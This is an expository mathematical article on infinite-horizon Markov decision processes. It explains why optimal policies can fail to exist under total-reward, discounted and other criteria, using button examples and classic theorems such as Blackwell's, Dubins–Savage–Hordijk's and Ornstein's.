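# Optimality criteria for infinite-horizon decision processes without optimal policies

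## What is an infinite-horizon decision process, and how can it lack an optimal policy?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, each of which earns a reward and influences the situations the agent will face later. The model dates from the 1950s and developed in operations research, though engineers, economists and computer scientists now use it too. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook of the field, Feinberg and Shwartz mention inventory control and telecommunications protocols among its applications. The process has a finite horizon if the decisions end at a known date, and an infinite horizon if they never end. An infinite horizon is a convenient assumption for a system that will run for a long time with no natural end, such as a queue whose manager adjusts the speed of service every second.

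With a finite horizon, the agent adds up the rewards, and if there are finitely many states and actions, some policy always achieves the largest expected total, as Kallenberg points out in *Finite State and Action MDPs*. An infinite horizon has no last step from which to reason backwards. For example, a button might give a larger reward the longer the agent waits before pressing it. With 100 steps available, the agent should press at step 100. With an infinite horizon, pressing at any step is worse than pressing one step later, and never pressing earns nothing, so the agent can do well but has no optimal policy.

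### States, actions and rewards

At each step t = 1, 2, 3, … the agent observes the system's state s and chooses an action a from those available in that state. It then receives a real-valued reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Costs are represented as negative rewards. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) gives the example of a retailer's software that checks the stock every midnight and decides how much to order. The stock level is the state and the order is the action.

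"Markov" means that r and p depend on the past only through the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters. In an infinite-horizon model, r and p usually do not depend on the date either. If r changes with the date, the modeler must include the date in the state, so a problem that looks small can need infinitely many states.

### Policies and the streams they generate

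A history is the record of states and actions up to the present: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₜ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action at every step, and policies differ in how much of the history they use. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A time-dependent policy (called a "Markov policy" in most of the literature) may also use the step number, and a history-dependent policy may use the whole record. Any of these can be deterministic or randomized. A randomized policy sets a probability for each action and then picks one at random. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that authors disagree on whether "stationary" implies "not randomized".

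Suppose the system has only two states, "not yet pressed" and "pressed". "Press at once" is a stationary policy. "Press at step 5" is not stationary, because it acts differently at steps 4 and 5 even though the state is "not yet pressed" at both. "Press with probability one half at every step" is stationary and randomized, and under it the agent eventually presses with probability 1.

Once the starting state and the policy are fixed, each step has an expected reward. The sequence of these expected rewards, u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, …), is the policy's reward stream. For a deterministic time-dependent policy, matrix multiplication gives the stream. Let Qₜ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy's choices at step t, and let rₜ be the vector of rewards for those choices, with one entry per state. Then uₜ is the starting state's entry in the product Q₁Q₂⋯Qₜ₋₁rₜ.

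An agent can generate the same streams without remembering its full history. Kallenberg credits Derman and Strauch with the theorem that, for any starting state and any policy, some policy that depends only on the current state and the step, possibly randomized, gives every state and action the same probability at every step as the original policy does. An agent that cares only about expected rewards can therefore ignore how it reached its current state, though it sometimes needs to know what step it is on.

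### Criteria

An optimality criterion is a ranking of reward streams. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) treats it as a transitive relation, "at least as good as", that may leave some pairs of streams unranked. A policy is optimal if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as every other policy's. An MDP doesn't include such a ranking, and Kallenberg writes that no single criterion is the right one for the infinite horizon. Five families of criteria dominate the literature. Discounting multiplies each reward by a power of a discount factor γ below 1 before adding. The total-reward criterion adds the rewards without weights. The long-run average, or gain, divides the accumulated reward by the number of steps. Overtaking and catching-up criteria track the difference between two policies' accumulated rewards over time. Blackwell optimality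 requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1.

### Least upper bound and maximum

Much of what follows rests on the difference between a least upper bound and a maximum. Suppose a player names a number below 1 and receives that amount. Any permitted x is worse than (1 + x)/2, which is larger and still below 1, so the player has no best choice. The number 1 is the least upper bound of the possible winnings because no permitted number exceeds it, and nothing smaller than 1 has that property. But 1 is not a maximum, because a maximum has to be one of the permitted numbers. If the rule were "at most 1", then 1 would also be a maximum, and the player would name it.

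When a criterion gives each policy a number, the value of a decision process is the least upper bound of those numbers over all policies. A policy is optimal if its number equals the value, and ε-optimal if its number is within ε of the value. So a process can have a definite value but no optimal policy.

### The four buttons

The naming game consists of one decision with infinitely many options. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020) contains a standard way of spreading such a decision over time. A "ladder" of states replaces the single state, and on each rung the agent either takes that rung's option or climbs to the next rung. Besides the original options, the agent can now climb forever without taking any of them. The paper counts this as a loss, which is needed to keep the two versions equivalent.

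Four small MDPs, each with one button, will serve as test cases. In each, the agent may press the button once, at any step t, and receives a reward of 0 for waiting.

| Button | Payment if the agent presses at step t | Reward stream for t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1, once | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … |
| Rising | 1 − 2^(−t), once | 0, 0, 7/8, 0, 0, … |
| Unbounded | t, once | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, … |
| Rising annuity | 1 − 2^(−t) at every step from t on | 0, 0, 7/8, 7/8, 7/8, … |

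The fixed button needs only two states, "not yet pressed" and "pressed". The other three buttons need infinitely many states because they can give infinitely many different rewards, and with finitely many states and actions the table of rewards r(s, a) has only finitely many entries. Each waiting date must be a separate state, a rung of the ladder, and the annuity needs a further state for each reward level.

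The rising annuity is a slightly altered version of an old example. Derman (1966), in *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes*, presents it in terms of costs and attributes it to Ashok Maitra. The agent moves along a line of states at a cost of one unit per step. At any state i it can leave the line for good and incur a cost of wᵢ per step forever after, where wᵢ falls towards zero as i increases. Setting wᵢ = 2^(−i) and defining the reward as one minus the cost gives the annuity, apart from a one-step delay before the payments begin.

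### Infinite and undefined totals

An optimal policy can be missing because the criterion fails to assign usable numbers. Puterman and Chan distinguish streams whose running totals converge, diverge or oscillate. An agent that presses the rising annuity at step 1 collects 1/2 per step forever, and one that presses at step 2 collects 3/4 per step forever. Both totals are infinite, so the total-reward criterion cannot rank one above the other, even though the second agent is ahead from step 4 onwards and the gap keeps growing. A stream that alternates between 1 and −1 has running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so it has no total unless the modeler uses their lower or upper limit.

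One safeguard is the General Convergence Condition, on which Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* bases a unified theory. It requires that, for every starting state and every policy, the positive rewards alone have a finite expected sum. Negative rewards can still make the total minus infinity, but the total is always defined. The fixed and rising buttons satisfy the condition, but the annuity and, less obviously, the unbounded button do not. An agent that presses the unbounded button at step 2ⁿ with probability 2^(−n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …, has an expected payment of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, although every payment it could receive is finite.

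### A bound that no policy reaches

The rising button passes that test and still has no optimal policy. Pressing at step 1, 2 or 3 gives a reward of 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8, respectively. The least upper bound of the rewards is 1, but pressing at any step gives less than 1. Randomizing does not help, because a weighted average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) contains a theorem that an optimal policy exists if the set of policies is compact (every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy in the set) and a policy's value varies continuously with the policy. Suppose two policies count as close if they agree on a long initial run of states. With finitely many actions in each state, the set of deterministic stationary policies is then compact, so if none of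 them is optimal within the set, the value must be discontinuous. In the rising button example, the policies "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on converge to "never press", but their payments converge to 1, while never pressing pays 0. In the naming game, compactness fails because the named numbers converge to 1, which is not permitted. Putting that game on a ladder adds the missing limit, but this limit is the worst available policy.

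The same structure occurs in problems without payments. Suppose a press at step t reaches a target with probability 1 − 2^(−t) and otherwise leads to a dead end. For an agent that wants only to reach the target, pressing later is always better. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) notes that optimal strategies can fail to exist even for this very simple objective when there are infinitely many states. An optimal policy can also fail to exist when payments are discounted. In an example from *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1972), the payment for stopping in state i is (1 − 1/i)γ^(−i), and waiting moves the agent from i to i + 1. The growth in the payment exactly cancels the discount, leaving the factor 1 − 1/i, which always increases with waiting.

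Sometimes only a restricted class of policies lacks an optimum. Xia and colleagues discuss an example from Puterman's textbook in which the agent in state i can climb to state i + 1 for no reward or stay and collect 1 − 1/i. Under the long-run average, a deterministic stationary policy earns 0 if it climbs forever, or 1 − 1/i if it settles in state i, so none earns 1. But an agent that collects i times in each state i before climbing receives 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, …, and the average of this stream tends to 1. This works because the agent can still climb after collecting, whereas pressing the rising annuity is irrevocable, so no comparable policy is available there.

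With finitely many states and actions, these difficulties mostly disappear. There are then only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so one of them must have the highest value among them. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, in *How to Play in Infinite MDPs*, state as a known fact that such a policy is optimal among all policies for a wide range of objectives. Finiteness doesn't guarantee an optimal policy under every criterion, though. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, constructed a counterexample with three states and deterministic transitions. At every odd step, the agent chooses either a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step, or 0 now and 1 at the next.

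The problem comes from how the criterion weights the steps. Each step has weight zero, so only infinite sets of steps count. Half of the total weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half lies entirely on the multiples of 2, and also entirely on the multiples of 4, of 8, and of every higher power of two. The agent can collect this second half by delaying its reward just before each multiple of 2ⁿ, for some n, and the larger n is, the less it gives up on the odd steps. Its payoff is 1 − 2^(−n), the same sequence as for the rising button. If it never delays, it gets 1/2. The weighting is contrived, and Flesch and colleagues cite a theorem of Neyman under which a stationary optimal policy always exists if the weights respect ordinary long-run frequencies.

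### Streams that cannot be ranked

In the remaining case nothing is infinite and no bound recedes. The criterion is simply silent about some pairs of streams. Jonsson gives a three-state example, adapted from Denardo and Miller, in which the agent makes a single choice that matters. With one of the rewards set to 1, the choice is between these two streams:

u = 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
v = 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

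The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, … for u and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … for v, so the lead of u over v alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Neither stream stays ahead, so neither choice is optimal under a criterion that ranks streams by which is eventually ahead.

Whether the example has an optimal policy depends on the definition of "optimal". Jonsson requires an optimal policy to be at least as good as every rival. Some work on economic growth requires only that no rival be strictly better, and by that standard both choices in the example are optimal. The ranking can be extended to compare more pairs, but only up to a limit. Jonsson cites a result that no explicitly definable ranking can compare all streams of 0s and 1s while also counting every improvement at a single step as a gain and treating two streams as equally good when they differ only by a swap of two entries.

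## When does discounting guarantee an optimal policy?

The discounted value of a policy π from a starting state s is

v(s, π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the expectation under π, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward lies between −M and M, the value lies between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ). Every policy then has a finite value, and the criterion can rank any two of them. At γ = 0.9, an annuity of 1/2 per step forever is worth 5.

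Discounting also reduces the value of delayed rewards, so there is a best step at which to press the rising button. At γ = 0.9, pressing it at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.500, 0.675, 0.709 and 0.683, respectively. Pressing later is worth still less, so the optimal choice is step 3.

If rewards are bounded, γ is below 1 and each state has finitely many actions, then some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. This general result goes back to a 1965 paper by David Blackwell. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* proves it for finitely many states, and the same argument works for a countably infinite number.

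### The contraction argument

Let V(s) be the least upper bound of v(s, π) over all policies. The Bellman equation states that

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the best value from s is the reward now plus the discounted best value from wherever the system goes next, with the action chosen to make this sum as large as possible.

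V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so the equation does not give V directly. The proof treats the right-hand side as an operation T, called the Bellman operator, on bounded tables with one number per state. Replacing V with such a table w on the right-hand side produces a new table, Tw. A table solves the Bellman equation exactly when T leaves it unchanged.

Let the distance between two tables w and u be the largest gap between their entries in any state, written ‖w − u‖. For a given state and action, the reward r(s, a) is the same in both calculations and cancels. What remains is γ times a weighted average of the gaps between w and u, and an average cannot exceed the largest gap. So for each action the two results differ by at most γ‖w − u‖. Maximizing over actions cannot widen this, because the maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding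 entries. Therefore

‖Tw − Tu‖ ≤ γ‖w − u‖.

An operation with this property is a contraction when the factor is below 1. It cannot leave two different tables unchanged, because it would have to bring them closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one bounded table solves the equation, and repeatedly applying T to any bounded table produces tables that converge to that solution. This is value iteration, which Kallenberg traces to Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a starting table of zeros is wrong by at most 10 in any state, and after 44 rounds the error is below 0.1.

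*Infinite horizon MDPs* (2024), a set of lecture notes, connects the solution to policies by cutting the process off after n steps. Applying T to the table of zeros n times gives the best discounted total over those steps. Later rewards can change the total by at most γⁿM/(1 − γ), which tends to zero as n grows. So the solution is V, and no policy can do better, even one that randomizes or remembers its whole history.

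Each state has finitely many actions, so at least one attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Choosing one such action for each state defines a stationary policy. Replacing the maximum with this policy's action gives an equation that also defines a contraction, so its only bounded solution is the policy's own value. V solves this equation too, because the policy's actions attain the maximum. The policy's value is therefore V, and the policy is optimal.

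Boundedness matters because the equation can have spurious unbounded solutions. In an example from *Infinite horizon MDPs*, the state is a nonnegative number s, which moves to s/γ at every step. All costs are zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. But the equation reads V(s) = γV(s/γ), and V(s) = αs satisfies it for any α, because discounting exactly cancels the growth in V at each step. Only α = 0 gives a bounded solution.

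A second proof uses the compactness theorem that Xia and colleagues state. Two policies that agree for the first n steps can differ in discounted value by at most 2γⁿM/(1 − γ), so the value varies continuously with the policy. For the rising button, the discounted reward for pressing at step n tends to 0 as n grows, and never pressing also gives 0. Discounting therefore removes the discontinuity that prevented an optimum under total reward.

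When there is a continuum of states, applying T can produce a function outside the class with which the proof began. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, repeats an example in which states and actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and the reward is 1 on a certain set of state-action pairs and 0 elsewhere. That set is Borel, the standard kind of set to which probability theory assigns probabilities, but the set of states from which some action earns 1 is not Borel, so the problem arises the first time T is applied. Continuity assumptions avoid it. Light lists a case in which an optimal stationary policy exists because the action sets are compact, the transitions are continuous, and the reward function is bounded and upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps downwards in the limit.

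### Discounting as a chance of survival

In economics, γ is usually the present value of one unit of reward at the next step. It can also be the probability that the process continues for another step. Suppose a machine earns 1 per day and breaks down for good with probability 1 − γ at the end of each day. It is still working on day t with probability γ^(t−1), so its expected earnings that day are also γ^(t−1), and its expected lifetime earnings equal the discounted sum. Feinberg explains that the modeler formalizes this by adding a "grave" state with no rewards and no exit, to which the system moves with probability 1 − γ at every step. Adding up the rewards without discounting in the enlarged process then gives the same values as discounting in the original.

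On this reading, an agent facing the rising button at step 3 can take 7/8 now or try for 15/16. With a 10% chance of dying first, waiting is worth about 0.84, which is less than the 0.875 it can take now.

The chance of survival has to be the same at every step, whatever the agent's age, state or action. An agent that has survived 1,000 steps then has the same prospects as a new one, which fits the result that a stationary policy is good enough. If the chance is constant but unknown, the discount is no longer geometric. Shwartz, in *Death and Discounting* (2001), argues that an objective combining several discount factors generally represents partial information rather than several time scales. For example, suppose the survival chance per step is either 0.5 or 0.99, with equal probability. The weight on step t is then the average of 0.5^(t−1) and 0.99^(t−1). Each step the agent survives is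 evidence for the higher chance, so its probability of surviving the next step rises from 0.745 towards 0.99. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) cites work from 1998 and 2005 that also interprets discount functions as uncertainty about the hazard rate.

### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and those after the first n steps add up to γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is a share γⁿ of the total. This share is at most ε when n is at least ln ε / ln γ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this number, rounded up, the ε-effective horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) sets ε at one half.

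| γ | Mean lifetime on the survival reading | Steps that hold half the weight | Steps that hold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 acts forever, but the first 69 steps carry half of the total discount weight. Hutter points out that for every such effective horizon, some task requires a longer one. For example, looking 5 moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

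The theorem guarantees an optimal policy for each γ, but that policy can be very short-sighted. In an example from *Markov Decision Problems*, a safe action gives a reward of 5 at every step. A risky action gives 10 now and 10 at the next step, after which the system has a 90% chance of receiving −100 at every step forever and a 10% chance of returning to the start. The two actions are equally good at γ ≈ 0.22, and the risky action is optimal below that value. A larger γ lengthens the effective horizon but keeps it finite, and letting γ tend to 1 leads to Blackwell optimality.

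### Two failures

Suppose a process has one state and infinitely many actions, n = 1, 2, 3, …, where action n pays 1 − 1/n. The Bellman operator is still a contraction if it uses the least upper bound over actions instead of the maximum, and the value is 1/(1 − γ). But, as in the naming game, no action attains the bound. Always choosing action n earns 1/(n(1 − γ)) less than the value, so at γ = 0.99 the agent needs n = 10,000 to come within 0.01 of it.

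ε-optimal policies always exist here, and Light's proof indicates how to build one. In every state the agent picks an action within ε(1 − γ) of the bound. The discounted losses then add up to at most ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. Discounting removes the difficulty when the agent has to climb a ladder to reach the better options, because climbing takes time. It does nothing when they are all available at once.

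The other failure comes from unbounded rewards. Suppose a button pays 1 if pressed at step 1, and the payment doubles at each later step. At γ = 0.9 the discounted payments are 1, 1.8, 3.24, 5.83, …, so waiting one more step to press is always better, but never pressing pays nothing. On the survival reading, the agent has less than a 0.6% chance of living to press at step 50, but the prize has grown more than enough to compensate. Randomizing doesn't help, because it only produces policies tied at infinity, as it can for the unbounded button under total reward. An agent that presses with probability 1/4 at each step, for example, has an infinite expected discounted payment.

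Unbounded rewards do not always rule out an optimal policy. Waiting one more step improves the discounted payment only if the prize grows by a factor of more than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 at γ = 0.9. The unbounded button, which pays t, grows by a factor of (t + 1)/t. This factor exceeds 1/γ at first and equals it at t = 9, so steps 9 and 10 tie for the best date, each worth about 3.87. With the doubling prize, the factor is always 2, so an agent with γ below 1/2 would press at once. In Hordijk and Tijms's counterexample, the growth factor falls towards 1/γ but always stays slightly above it.

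### Other discount sequences

An optimal policy exists for any nonnegative discount weights with a finite sum, not just powers of γ, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are finitely many actions and observations. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves this by the compactness argument.

However, the optimal policy may have to depend on the date. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, give an example with five states, only one of which offers a choice. There the agent can earn 3 and return two steps later, or earn 4 and return four steps later. The discount is geometric except that every sixth step, starting with the first, counts double. If the weight before doubling halves every two steps, always taking 3 is worth about 9.43 and always taking 4 about 9.40. The optimal policy is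 worth 10 and alternates forever, taking 4 on a double step and then 3, which brings the agent back in time for the next double step. Carmon and Shwartz also prove that for a class of smoother weights, including mixtures of geometric ones like the survival example above, some optimal policy becomes stationary from a certain step on.

An agent that recalculates its plan as it goes may also reverse its earlier choices. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, so after 30 days they change their minds. A discount is time-consistent if it never causes such a reversal. In 1955 Robert Strotz showed that if weights depend only on the delay from the present, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter derive this from a more general theorem. For a discount to be time-consistent, the weights used at step k must be proportional,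 from k onwards, to the weights used at step 1. If the agent applies the same list of weights at every step, starting from the present, then the ratio between neighboring weights must be constant, so the list is geometric.

An inconsistent agent can have an optimal plan at every step and still end up with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that counts the current and the next reward equally and ignores the rest. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 it plans to collect 2/3 at step 2, but at step 2 it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it goes on waiting forever. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at step 3. An agent that foresees its own changes of mind could treat its later selves as other players in a game. Here the game has two equilibria, "collect at odd steps" and "collect at even steps", with different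 payoffs. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistency by the sum of the changes in the weights from step to step, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, do little harm.

Weights tied to dates instead of delays can be time-consistent without being geometric. Hutter favors weights such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k. The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, so half of the remaining weight at step k lies in the next k steps. The agent's horizon therefore grows in proportion to its age, and nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter also proves that, for any decreasing weights with a finite sum and any bounded reward stream, the long-run average reward equals the limit, as the agent ages, of the normalized discounted value (the weighted average of future rewards), if both exist. Under geometric weights, the limit of the discounted value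 can fail to exist even for the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, because a bounded horizon always gives extra weight to whichever reward comes next.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to time-consistent discount sequences that decay faster than a geometric one. Hutter's quadratic weights decay more slowly than that, so the extension does not cover them.

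## When rewards are simply added up, what rules out waiting forever?

Under the total-reward criterion, the value of a policy π from state s is v(s, π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], which is the discounted value with γ = 1. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = supₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where "sup" means the least upper bound. V still solves this equation if all the totals are well defined, as van der Wal proved in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1981). But with γ = 1 the Bellman operator no longer has to bring two tables closer together, so the equation can have many solutions.

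The fixed button pays 1 no matter when the agent presses it. Let x be the table's entry for "not yet pressed", and let the entry for "pressed" be 0. Pressing gives 1 and waiting leads back to the same state, so the equation is x = max(1, x), which holds for every x from 1 upwards. Even x = 5 is a solution, although no agent can get more than 1 from this button. With that solution, an agent that waits forever is always in a state valued at 5 but never collects anything, and the equation does not rule this out.

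### Positive, negative and convergent models

Much of the classical theory deals with rewards of a single sign. In a positive model every reward is zero or more, so the running total never falls. David Blackwell studied these models in 1967, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 18* lists investment and gambling among their applications. In a negative model every reward is zero or less, as in inventory control or robotics, where the agent tries to minimize total cost. The classic study is Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966). A convergent model can have rewards of both signs. Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* defines it as one in which the absolute values of the rewards have a finite expected sum under every policy.

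The General Convergence Condition is weaker, because it requires a finite expected sum only for the positive rewards. It covers convergent models, negative models, positive models with finite totals, and discounted models with bounded rewards once the modeler has added the grave state. It excludes a loop on which the agent alternately receives rewards of 1 and −1 forever. Bertsekas (2015) points out in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* that in shortest-path problems with such loops, which are cycles of length zero, V may not even solve the Bellman equation.

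The condition applies to each policy separately, but van der Wal shows that it also keeps V below infinity. Otherwise an agent could randomize over better and better policies, as with the unbounded button, and its expected positive rewards would be infinite, which would violate the condition.

In a positive model, V is the smallest nonnegative solution of the Bellman equation. For the fixed button, that solution is x = 1. In a negative model, V is the largest nonpositive solution.

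In positive models, every solution w ≥ 0 of the optimality equation satisfies V ≤ w. Under any policy starting from state s, the expected reward over n steps plus the expected value of w at the state reached is at most w(s). Since w ≥ 0, the expected reward alone is also at most w(s). This holds for every n, so no policy has an expected total reward above w(s).

For negative models, suppose w ≤ 0 solves the optimality equation. Given any ε > 0, the agent can take actions that fall short of the least upper bound in the equation by at most ε/2 at step 1, ε/4 at step 2, and so on. Starting from state s, its expected total reward over n steps plus the expected value of w at the state it then reaches is at least w(s) − ε. Because w ≤ 0, the expected reward alone is at least w(s) − ε. This holds for every n and every ε > 0, so V ≥ w.

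### A policy must waste nothing and collect everything

In the 1960s, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage found two conditions that together make a gambling strategy optimal. Hordijk (1974), in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Potential Theory*, extended their result to decision processes with a reward or cost at every step.

Define the loss from action a in state s as

ℓ(s, a) = V(s) − r(s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

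This is what the agent loses by taking a now, even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation implies that this loss is never negative. A policy is conserving if it only takes actions with zero loss. Hordijk calls any other action an "irremediable mistake", since no later choice can make up for it.

A policy is equalizing if E[V(sₙ₊₁)], the expected value still available after n steps, does not stay positive in the limit. Hordijk explains the name by saying that, in the long run, the agent's earnings must equal the value given by V.

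The theorem states that if V(s) is finite, a policy is optimal from s exactly when it is conserving and equalizing. To prove it, rearrange the definition of the loss so that the reward stands alone on one side. Then take expectations under the policy and add up the first n steps. Each V term except the first and the last cancels against its neighbor, leaving

E[r₁ + … + rₙ] = V(s) − E[ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ] − E[V(sₙ₊₁)].

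The expected reward collected through step n equals V(s), minus the expected value lost through the agent's choices, minus the expectation of V(sₙ₊₁), the value still available. As n grows, the expected collected reward tends to v(s, π). The accumulated losses are never negative. If the policy's value is finite, the expected remaining value cannot be negative in the limit either, because V(sₙ₊₁) is at least what the policy itself goes on to earn after step n, and those later earnings tend to zero in expectation. The policy therefore falls short of V(s) by the total expected loss plus the limit of the expected remaining value, and it attains V(s) exactly when both are zero.

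For the fixed button, V is 1 before the press and 0 after it. Counting immediate reward plus remaining value, pressing yields 1 + 0 and waiting yields 0 + 1. Neither action loses value, so every policy is conserving, including "always wait". But under "always wait" the expected remaining value is still 1 after every step, so the policy is not equalizing and earns 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

An agent can also miss only part of the value. Suppose that, if it has not yet pressed, it presses with probability 1/4 at step 1, 1/8 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3, and so on. These probabilities shrink so fast that it never presses in about 58% of runs, so it earns about 0.42 on average. If it instead presses with probability 1/2 at every step, the expected value left after n steps is 2^(−n), which tends to zero, and the policy is optimal. Delay does no harm here as long as the agent is certain to press eventually.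 With the rising button, pressing at step t loses 2^(−t), and never pressing is not equalizing, so no policy meets both conditions.

The equalizing condition therefore rules out waiting forever, and in many models it holds automatically. With discounting and rewards between −M and M, the expected value still available after n steps, discounted to the start, is at most γⁿM/(1 − γ). This bound tends to zero, so any conserving policy is optimal, and the agent only has to find an action that attains the maximum in each state. Hordijk shows that, without discounting, the condition holds if V is bounded and the process ends with probability 1 under the policy. Even with discounting, the condition can fail if V is unbounded. In Hordijk and Tijms's counterexample, V grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step of waiting, so its discounted value never falls, and waiting forever is conserving but not equalizing.

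### Why costs and rewards need different tests

In a negative model, V is never positive, so there is never a positive amount left to collect. Every policy is therefore equalizing, and any conserving policy is optimal. If each state has finitely many actions, at least one action in each state has zero loss, and choosing such an action in every state gives a stationary optimal policy. Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost Markov Decision Processes*, shows that under the General Convergence Condition, if V is nowhere positive, a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it is conserving, even if some individual rewards are positive.

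The fixed button shows that this test fails in positive models. There the agent can instead test the policy's own value. If v(s, π), as a function of the state s, solves the Bellman equation, then π is optimal. This is because V is the smallest nonnegative solution, so a policy whose value is a solution must earn at least V. "Press now" passes, since its value is 1 and max(1, 1) = 1. "Always wait" has value 0 and fails, since max(1, 0) = 1, not 0.

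This second test amounts to checking that the agent cannot gain by taking one different action and then returning to the policy. In a positive model that is enough, because an agent that could gain by deviating forever could get nearly the same gain by deviating for a long but finite time. The rewards it would miss after that are small, and returning to the policy cannot reduce the total it has already collected.

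In a negative model, a suboptimal policy can pass the single-deviation test because returning to the policy after a deviation can bring a negative reward. Suppose the agent can stay where it is with reward 0 or leave for good with reward −1. This is the fixed button with its sign reversed, and the MIT OpenCourseWare slides treat the two together. Leaving immediately has value −1, and so does waiting one step and then leaving. No single deviation helps, so leaving immediately passes the test. But waiting forever has value 0, so it is optimal.

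### An ever smaller cost

Conserving actions may not exist when a state has infinitely many actions. Van der Wal gives an example with one state. At every step the agent chooses a number a, greater than 0 and at most 1, and receives a reward of −a.

If the agent pays ε/2 at step 1, ε/4 at step 2, ε/8 at step 3 and so on, it pays ε in total. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, V = 0. No policy attains this value, because the first payment is always above zero. In terms of the theorem, every policy is equalizing but none is conserving, since paying a has a loss of exactly a. For the fixed button, "always wait" is conserving but not equalizing.

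Because there is only one state, a stationary policy must pay the same amount at every step or draw the amount from the same distribution. Its expected cost per step is therefore a fixed positive number, and its expected total cost is infinite. Policies that use the step number can bring the total as close to zero as the agent likes. The agent can also do this without a clock if it remembers its last payment and halves it each time.

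In a discounted model, the agent could make an error of ε(1 − γ) at every step and still be ε-optimal, but at γ = 1 that permitted error is zero. The errors therefore have to shrink over time, and in this example the agent can't tell from the state how small they should be by now. Van der Wal uses the same schedule of ε/2, ε/4, … to prove that if V is nowhere positive, some time-dependent policy is ε-optimal from every starting state.

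A similar example works with finite costs. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) summarizes a three-state system that Donald Ornstein described in a 1969 paper. The agent moves back and forth between a and b. Each time it leaves a, it picks a whole number n, and with probability 1/n it moves to c permanently and loses a dollar. If it always picks the same n, it is certain to reach c eventually and lose the dollar. If it picks numbers that grow fast enough, such as 100, 200, 400, …, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 2%.

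Feinberg reports that, under the General Convergence Condition with countably many states, stationary policies can fall short only in examples of this kind, at states where V is zero and no action is conserving. Outside these states, a nearly optimal policy can always be stationary.

Having finitely many actions also removes the problem. Van der Wal proved that in this case, for each starting state and each ε, some stationary policy is ε-optimal. He takes an ε-optimal time-dependent policy and finds a finite set of states that contains the start and in which the agent collects nearly all its positive rewards. Outside that set he counts only the negative rewards, and for these a conserving stationary policy is optimal. Inside it, with finitely many states and actions and a terminal reward for leaving, some stationary policy is optimal. Joining the two policies loses at most 3ε.

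### Ornstein's theorem

A positive model can also lack an optimal policy, but stationary policies do much better there. Ornstein proved that if there are countably many states and V is finite, then for every ε above 0 some stationary policy f satisfies

v(s, f) ≥ (1 − ε)V(s) for every state s.

The guarantee holds regardless of the number of actions. It is multiplicative, so the agent gives up at most a fixed percentage of the value. With the rising button, the agent can climb to rung n and press there, or press at once if it starts higher up. This earns at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−n) of the available value from every rung.

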